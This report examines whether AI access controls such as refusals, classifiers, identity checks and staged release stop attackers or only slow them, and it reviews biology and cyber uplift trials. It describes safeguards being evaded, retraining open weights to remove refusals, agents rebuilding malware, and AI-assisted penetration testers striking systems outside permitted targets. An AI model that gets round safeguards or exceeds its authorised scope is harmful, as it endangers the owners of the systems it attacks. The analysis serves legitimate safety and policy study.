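# Do AI Access Controls Stop Attackers or Only Slow Them Down?

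## What access controls, uplift and friction are

Access controls are measures that developers of advanced AI models use to limit who can use a model's capabilities and for what. For example, a chatbot refuses to help with a nerve agent, or a filter blocks a request for ransomware. Some developers also require a passport before giving a user access to a model's hacking skills, or keep a new model from the public for months. Access controls that work inside the service, such as refusals and filters, are also called safeguards.

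Developers use these controls to prevent misuse, especially cyberattacks and the making of chemical and biological weapons. The controls do not keep everyone out. One view holds that they rarely stop skilled attackers and mainly make their work slower and more expensive. If that is right, the controls' value depends on how much difference the added time and expense make, which depends as much on the attackers and defenders as on the software.

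A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, so that people can use it only through the developer's service or a licensed host. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it.

### The main kinds of control

The oldest safeguard is the refusal. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train the model on the ratings, so that it learns to turn down harmful requests. They also invent attacks and train the model to withstand them. Getting past a refusal takes persistence and some skill at finding a request the model will answer, and plenty of people have both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on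 AI safety, found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own tests of models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and it fell slowly over that period. It counts single successes, but someone with a long project would need to get past the safeguard repeatedly.

A blocking classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and stops those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says its cybersecurity classifiers block two groups of requests by default. The first covers work with almost no honest use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The second covers work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a software flaw to prove that it exists. Defenders can apply for an exemption for this second group. With a classifier in place,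 a misuser has to get past both it and the model's training. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth", in which one layer may stop a request that another misses.

Account bans make a failed attempt more of a setback. If the model only refuses, the user loses a few seconds. If the developer also monitors use and closes accounts, each failed attempt adds to a record, and a banned user has to start again under a new account, perhaps with a new means of payment.

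Identity checks add further friction. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Organisations also give a legal name, an address and a registration number. Passing the check takes no technical skill, but a misuser must either attach their real name to the misuse or obtain a false identity that passes inspection, and obtaining one is usually a crime in itself.

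Trusted access programmes go beyond identity checks by giving vetted users capabilities or looser safeguards that the public does not get. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, along with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the sensitive capabilities.

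How much such a programme asks varies a great deal by tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers in October 2026:

- Defense Access is open to individuals, who verify their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, is open only to organisations and covers up to 75 users. Applicants attest that they run background checks. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and produce a redacted report, a work contract or a client reference from the past twelve months. The target is two weeks, and in October reviews were running late.
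- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, covers up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and sets no target date.

Members must, with some exceptions, let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. To enter the upper tiers under false pretences, a misuser needs a professional history that outsiders can check, which is slow to build and hard to fake. This requirement does not stop a dishonest employee of a legitimate firm, who already has such a history.

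Staged release controls when people get access as well as who gets it. The developer gives a model, or parts of it, to a small group and expands the group over time. According to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, the stages leave time for safety research and for risks to emerge before more people have access. Each stage may last weeks, months or occasionally years. Someone outside the group who wants to misuse the model has to wait, find a way in, or make do with something else.

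The other access controls depend on the developer withholding the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without an account, a classifier or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. In the 2026 edition of the international review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress that publishing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but determined ones can still find a copy. While the developer keeps the weights, a misuser who wants that particular model without its safeguards has to steal them. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

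### Uplift, and uplift compared with what

An access control can prevent only the harm that an AI model would have added. The model's contribution, called uplift, is how much it improves someone's chance of success, speed or quality of work on a harmful task compared with what they would have used otherwise. Marginal uplift is the improvement over the best alternative available to them, such as the internet or a downloadable model.

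Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people without training attempt the same harmful task. Ten succeed using only the internet, 40 using a closed model, and 37 using a free, downloadable open-weight model. The closed model gives an uplift of 30 percentage points over the internet, a fourfold improvement, and a marginal uplift of 3 points over the open-weight model. If a perfect access control kept all 100 people out of the closed model, and they all switched to the open-weight one, it would prevent 3 successes, not 30.

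That result assumes that all of them can run the downloadable model. If half of the group cannot and fall back on the internet, the same control prevents 15 successes in that half and one or two in the other, about 16 in total. A model's marginal uplift therefore differs from person to person, and it changes whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and much of the argument about access controls depends on its length.

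Researchers do not agree on what uplift means or how to measure it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the term. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Two reports of "uplift" can therefore refer to different measurements.

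The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which assigns participants by chance to do a task with or without the model. One weakness peculiar to AI trials is that people in the group without the model may secretly use one anyway, which shrinks the measured difference. Researchers also disagree about what the trials are for. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times as strict as the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which draws on trial runs with volunteers, concludes instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that they should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions show where novices get stuck, but nobody can work out how many attacks a control prevents without estimating how much difference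 the model makes.

### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

The question "compared with what?" entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. In late 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. At the time, some researchers warned that people could use open models to learn how to make dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the same information was already on the internet.

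In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older tools such as web search. In their six-step method, an analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

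They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with no special skill produce pictures of a particular person, they run on a phone or a laptop, and no one can withdraw them once they are released. The method has held up better than the verdict on security flaws, which describes the models of early 2024, far weaker than those of 2026.

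The NTIA, which wrote the Commerce Department's report, adopted a stricter version of the idea in July 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if published weights posed more of it than closed weights, other technologies such as search engines, and models already published. The agency conceded that evidence for all three comparisons was hard to get, because researchers mostly study models after their release. It recommended monitoring open models but no mandatory restrictions (NTIA fact sheet, 2024).

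Marginal risk has a known flaw. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 edition that each new model may add little risk compared with the last one, yet the total may still grow large. To continue the example above, ten releases that each add 3 points look negligible one at a time but add 30 points together. The NTIA had earlier raised a version of this problem, writing that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. A second problem is that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

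### Friction and the work factor

Friction is the delay, cost and risk of exposure that a control adds for anyone it does not stop, including honest users. When OpenAI writes about reducing "friction", it means the trouble that safeguards cause security professionals whose legitimate requests resemble an attack.

The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the "work factor" in a set of principles for protecting information in computers. This principle, borrowed from physical security, compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the likely attacker's resources. They used a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities, to show that the same protection can be adequate against one attacker and weak against another. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need up to 26 days without sleep to find the password, while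 a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that for many protections nobody can calculate the work factor, because attackers don't try every key in turn. They wait for an accident or look for a design mistake, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. The same is true of the safeguards on AI models. No formula gives the number of attempts a refusal will survive, so friction has to be estimated from trials, incident reports, and the record of comparable controls on other dangerous goods.

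They also borrowed the principle that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes substitute for a stronger lock. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get the papers out, but the cabinet will show the damage. Account monitoring and data retention apply the same principle.

Friction can prevent harm in four ways, even when everyone who persists gets through:

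- People give up, because the task has become more trouble than it is worth to them.
- Plans shrink, because an attacker who has spent time and money on access has less of both for the attack.
- Attackers are noticed, because every extra attempt, application or purchase is another chance for someone to see them.
- Defenders use the time to repair weaknesses before the capability becomes widely available, a period known as the preparation window.

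### Kinds of attacker

How much friction matters depends on the attacker, and AI developers often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve AI companies' safety policies. Magic, a small developer, specified a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing. Others mentioned only "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and several did not describe attackers at all.

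Zhang proposes rating attackers on six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. For judging access controls, the broader properties of commitment, skill and money matter most. They divide attackers into four rough types.

| Attacker | Commitment | Skill | Money | Likely response to a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Hours or days | Low | Little | Drop the idea, or try whatever is easiest next |
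| Determined novice | Months | Low at first | Little to moderate | Keep trying, and learn slowly |
| Skilled individual or small crew | Weeks to months | High | Moderate | Switch to another tool or do the work by hand |
| Well-funded organisation or state | Years | High, across many people | Large | Use several routes at once, or build its own tools |

Real attackers do not always fit a row. Zhang's example is a small extremist cell with little money and poor equipment but good knowledge and plenty of time. A criminal gang may have money and skill but little commitment to any one target, because it wants a profit and can get it from another victim.

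An attacker's skill can reduce or increase the uplift they get from a model. Experts need only marginal help, as Zhang points out, so withholding the model takes less away from them. But they can also use partial help that a beginner could not. A model that gets one step in five wrong may be worthless to a novice but save an expert weeks, because the expert can spot the wrong step. Whether AI gives more uplift to weak or strong attackers therefore has to be measured task by task.

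### Two forms of the claim

The view that controls merely slow attackers down comes in two forms, which people often run together. The strong form says that access controls do nothing against skilled attackers. It needs four premises:

1. A skilled attacker who wants a restricted capability can get it, or something as good, by defeating the safeguard, passing the checks or switching to another tool.
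2. The detour costs so little that nobody gives up and nobody aims lower.
3. The detour does not make exposure more likely.
4. Defenders gain nothing from whatever time it takes.

If AI gives skilled attackers no uplift even without controls, then controls withhold nothing from them, and the same conclusion follows without the four premises. That lack of uplift would be good news, not a good reason to call the controls a failure.

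The weak form says that controls only delay skilled attackers. It needs three premises:

1. A skilled attacker gets the capability, or a match for it, sooner or later.
2. Getting there takes an appreciable amount of time or money.
3. Very few skilled attackers give up, scale back or get caught on the way.

The strong form is easy to refute because it fails if any one of its four premises is false and the shortcut is closed. The finding that attackers succeed about half the time in ten attempts supports part of the first premise and is irrelevant to the other three. The weak form is more plausible. Most of its claim is in the word "only", which rules out three of the four ways friction prevents harm and leaves just the work of defenders. Neither form covers opportunists or novices, who may be the people the controls stop most often.

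The weak form also does not show that controls are hardly worth having. People tend to draw that conclusion, but it requires the further premise that defenders will waste the delay.

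## How much AI helps novices in biology

An access control can take away only the help a model adds, so a trial that measures uplift also gives an upper limit on what any control over that model can achieve. The limit applies to people like the participants, doing similar work with a model of similar ability. A trial yields a range for uplift, so the limit is the top of that range, which can be well above the best estimate.

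### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves molecular biology in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' blocking classifiers were off, so the trial measured what a novice could get from a model without that safeguard.

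Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

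Three of the five tasks were the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Making a virus in a laboratory requires all three skills, so the main measure was the share of people who completed all three tasks. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task.

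| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the main result is consistent with AI either helping or hindering novices. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard formula applied to the same counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse than the internet group to 7 points better. So a perfect control on mid-2025 models would have prevented at most about seven completions per 100 novices, and perhaps none.

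The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). That result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but its P value is well above the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

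After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. Their best estimate was that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. They also split the work into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step. AI seems to have helped people get further, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks. This is less reassuring than the headline result, because a determined novice might have a year instead of eight weeks.

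The trial was also too small to reliably detect whether AI helped. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks were separate, and the DNA task was simplified. Other features may have led the trial to understate what AI can do. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and heavier users did no better than light ones. Secret use of AI in the comparison group was a minor problem. Four of its 76 members admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the results.

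### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect when novices did computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 people worked on eight sets of biology questions and design problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had several mid-2025 models. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four question sets with expert scores for comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

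The paper's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, but its abstract gives the result as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure in that form. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times as high.

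The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result on a written task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan as non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Earlier trials on written tasks found little benefit from AI. In OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain over the internet alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes both trials. The tasks differ too much for these results to establish a trend, but models had improved a great deal by 2025, and null results from earlier models are weak evidence about later ones.

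Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards, and infer that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The data do not support so strong a claim. The participants were answering test questions, many of them multiple-choice, and some may have had no difficulty because they never triggered a safeguard. Someone trying to make a weapon would ask for different things over a longer period, and a developer that monitors accounts could see the whole pattern.

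### Relative and absolute uplift

Relative uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and absolute uplift is the difference between the two in percentage points. These measures can rank the same results differently. On the computer tasks, AI multiplied accuracy by about 3.5 and added 12 points. For growing cells in the laboratory, it multiplied the success rate by only 1.25 but added 13.5 points. The relative uplift was therefore far larger on the computer tasks, although the absolute uplift was about the same for both.

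How many people a control would stop depends on their success rate without AI as well as on the odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 4.7, as in the AI Security Institute's study, AI would raise a success rate of 1% to about 4.5%, and one of 30% to about 67%. A perfect control would therefore prevent three or four successes per 100 attempts in the first case and 37 in the second.

Anyone counting prevented attacks needs the absolute increase in the success rate. But the increase measured in a trial does not carry over to real life, where the whole task is much harder and the starting rate is far lower. The ratio is more likely to carry over, though nobody has shown that it does. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could complete a dangerous project with the internet alone, and AI multiplied that rate by 1.42. AI would then add about four successes per 10,000 attempts. That increase would be negligible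 for ordinary crime, but it might still justify an expensive control against an attack that could kill a very large number of people.

### Why gains on paper may not reach the bench

On a written task, a person can copy the model's answer. Even so, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, and novices with AI scored 25%. Studies of written tasks therefore partly measure how good the model is and how willing people are to trust it. In a laboratory, correct instructions are not enough, because someone still has to do the work by hand.

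Much of that hands-on work is easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

AI mistakes are also harder for a novice to catch. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right materials. An expert might have noticed the error and still saved time.

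One of the computer tasks suggests another reason. Both groups received the central research paper on the problem, and the AI group lost its advantage, scoring 53% to the internet group's 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants had to read the paper but no longer had to search for the right source. If so, some of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding the right document, and a person who already has it gains less. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

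The gap between results on paper and results in the laboratory may not last. The AI Security Institute mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, the opposite of what the Massachusetts trial suggested. The institute gives no figures for a comparison group, so it is unclear how much AI contributed.

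METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the laboratory trial, recommends repeating it about every six months. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that most of the 77 guessed too high for both groups.

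| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate by the usual measure, since they expected about five times as many novices to finish without AI as actually did. Perhaps experienced researchers underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner. But the ratio implied by their two medians, 1.3, is the lowest of the forecasts in the table and matches the pooled analysis's estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks. That estimate is very uncertain, so the match may be luck. Still, the virologists seem to have misjudged how much AI helps less than they misjudged how well novices do without it.

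The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When they were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five, their median rose only to 0.7%. In their view, the risk depends on novices' laboratory skill but also on many other factors.

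The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters made these cautious estimates just after learning that their predictions for the first trial had been too high. By contrast, AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Newer models and developers' thresholds

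Active Site plans to repeat its trial. For now, the evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from developers' own tests, which use written tasks and usually recruit people with doctorates.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards published with it in April 2026, describes one such test. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly better than six people with only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. These averages are rough because the groups were small. An earlier group using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer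 than the Opus 4.6 group, though its members could spread their hours over an extra day.

Anthropic uses such tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger protection. It has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
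- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

CB-1 describes almost exactly the people in the laboratory trial. In Anthropic's own tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 gave notable uplift on planning tasks, which helped persuade the company to put stricter safeguards on it. The laboratory trial also included Opus 4 among its models, and AI made no significant difference to the main result. These findings are compatible because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and Anthropic was acting on a possibility. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, but treats its models as if they do.

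CB-2 has become the harder threshold to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded the same about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the extra restrictions on advanced biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5, so a model can face tighter controls without meeting the threshold.

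The policy's threshold has changed. In an earlier version, the threshold was whether a model could bring a team of new biology PhDs close to the level of a state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further update to the threshold for novel weapons.

In an independent review, MCNAIR objects that the Mythos 5.1 decision relies heavily on human judgment and may involve fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. On a scale from 0 to 4, one of the three chemists rated the model 0, while the other two rated it 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. Replacing one of them could have changed the overall result.

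Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the November decision on Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

The results he quotes include an estimate of uplift in working time, which is rare in this literature. Participants in one exercise had 16 hours to produce a research design. Graders estimated that reproducing the designs without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. For a team like that, losing access to the model would turn two days' work into roughly three weeks'. This estimate of the delay rests on the graders' opinion, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

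These exercises also suggest that the people who gain most may be scientists working just outside their own field. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, which used a defensive task, graders could not reliably tell general biologists' plans from specialists' when each worked with an expert in using AI. In the tests on weapons, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while those who did not included the errors in their plans. A trial with undergraduates therefore cannot show the most help that a control could take away from such scientists. Developers are concerned about these scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

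Anthropic now separates users this way. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

### The comparison that nobody has made

Measuring what a control on a closed model prevents would require comparing people who use that model with people who use the best open-weight one. None of these trials did so. Hong and colleagues compared people using three companies' closed models with people using the internet, and blocked every other vendor's models. The computer-task study and the AI Security Institute's study also used the internet as their comparison. Anthropic added older Claude models as a comparison, and its April card measures uplift against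 the tools available in 2023.

A 2023 baseline is reasonable for judging how dangerous a model is in itself, but it overstates the effect of an access control, because people whose accounts are blocked can still use tools that have become available since 2023. The other trials use the internet as their baseline. That suits people who cannot run an open-weight model, but it overstates how much help a control takes away from people who can run one and get more from it than from a search engine.

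The main difficulty in adding a third group to a trial is the number of participants needed. METR notes that most of the cost is fixed, so including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. If 6.6% of people finish with the internet alone and AI multiplies that by 1.42, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between a closed model and a good open-weight one is probably smaller still, so detecting it would take even more people. Researchers could use fewer participants if they compared how far people progressed or how long they took, since those measures separated the groups in Massachusetts better than the number who finished did.

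## What AI adds for skilled cyber attackers, and what being blocked costs them

Access controls should be least effective against skilled hackers, who already have other tools and can usually pay for a substitute. An AI model can also run a cyberattack itself, without the hands-on work that held novices back in the biology laboratory. If controls deprive even these attackers of something that matters to them, the strong form of the claim is false.

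### How much AI helps people hack

The closest counterpart to the biology trials is a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The 157 participants were novices or technically trained people, and none were expert attackers. They attempted practice attacks, and half could use leading AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed an attack from start to finish, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

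That result was out of date within months. In Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using instructions that required no security knowledge. The people in the trial had eight hours and a chatbot that told them what to try, while the agent ran the commands itself. No defenders were watching the practice systems, so a real network would be harder to attack. Even so, the trial's small effects are a poor guide to how much AI could help a hacker in 2026.

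The best evidence on skilled people with newer tools comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a study of penetration testers, who attack networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Each tester had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Experts scored each weakness a tester proved, giving more points for serious ones.

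| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 |
| Mean number of proven weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the best individual score came from someone working without it. When the researchers ran the agent with no human directing it, it scored 76, well above the average unaided tester, but never got into the internal network. The testers supplied some of the persistence. When one agent reported that it had run out of options, its tester told it to keep looking and it eventually got through, while another tester stopped after getting the same report.

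The study used one network and one model, and eight hours is short for a real attack. The agent ran a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. The model cost roughly $7.50, about 5% of what each participant was paid. The gains in the table therefore come from a cheap, lightly guarded model, the kind a hacker would fall back on after losing a Claude or ChatGPT account. The study did not measure how much more a better model would add.

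### Whether novices or experts gain more

Two controlled studies compared people at different skill levels, and in both the less skilled seemed to gain more from AI. One was the RAND trial, though its estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. The other, Basque, Doria and colleagues' *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), covered reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Its 24 novices and 24 experts each analyzed one program with AI and one without. AI roughly doubled the novices' rate of comprehension, bringing it level with the experts'. The experts' performance barely changed, and false suggestions sometimes misled them. The participants used models from 2024 and 2025, and the novices were already familiar with AI tools for this kind of work.

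Two reports on a large contest run by the training company Hack The Box conflict on whether AI helps stronger or weaker teams more. The contest included 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the AI-assisted teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The reports may conflict partly because they use different measures. A top team solves most challenges anyway, so AI can make it faster without adding much to its total. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed in other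 ways, so the contest is weak evidence for either conclusion.

Schachner and Wachter's *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (February 2026) followed a single novice student, who was also one of its authors. She had about six years' experience with computer systems but none with hacking. Using an AI agent, she solved four of five contest challenges. One took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours among the 29 competitors surveyed, and another took one hour, compared with 2.3. The study had no comparison without AI, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed. By her own account, it mainly helped her see where to start. That fits the RAND trial, in which novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack.

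Skill may matter less as agents take over more of the work. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live contest in which teams gave AI increasingly large tasks as the event went on. Agents working on their own beat most of the human teams and came second overall.

On balance, novices have gained more from AI on short, well-defined tasks, but the penetration testers' results show that experienced people can gain a great deal on a long, open-ended task. No study has compared novices and experts using a 2026 agent. Skilled attackers' uplift is well above zero, so they have something to lose if a control blocks their access.

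### What attackers have done with closed models

Trials show what people could do with AI, while developers' threat reports show what some attackers have done. The fullest recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include:

- A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.
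- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One breach of a software company went from first access to mass theft within hours.
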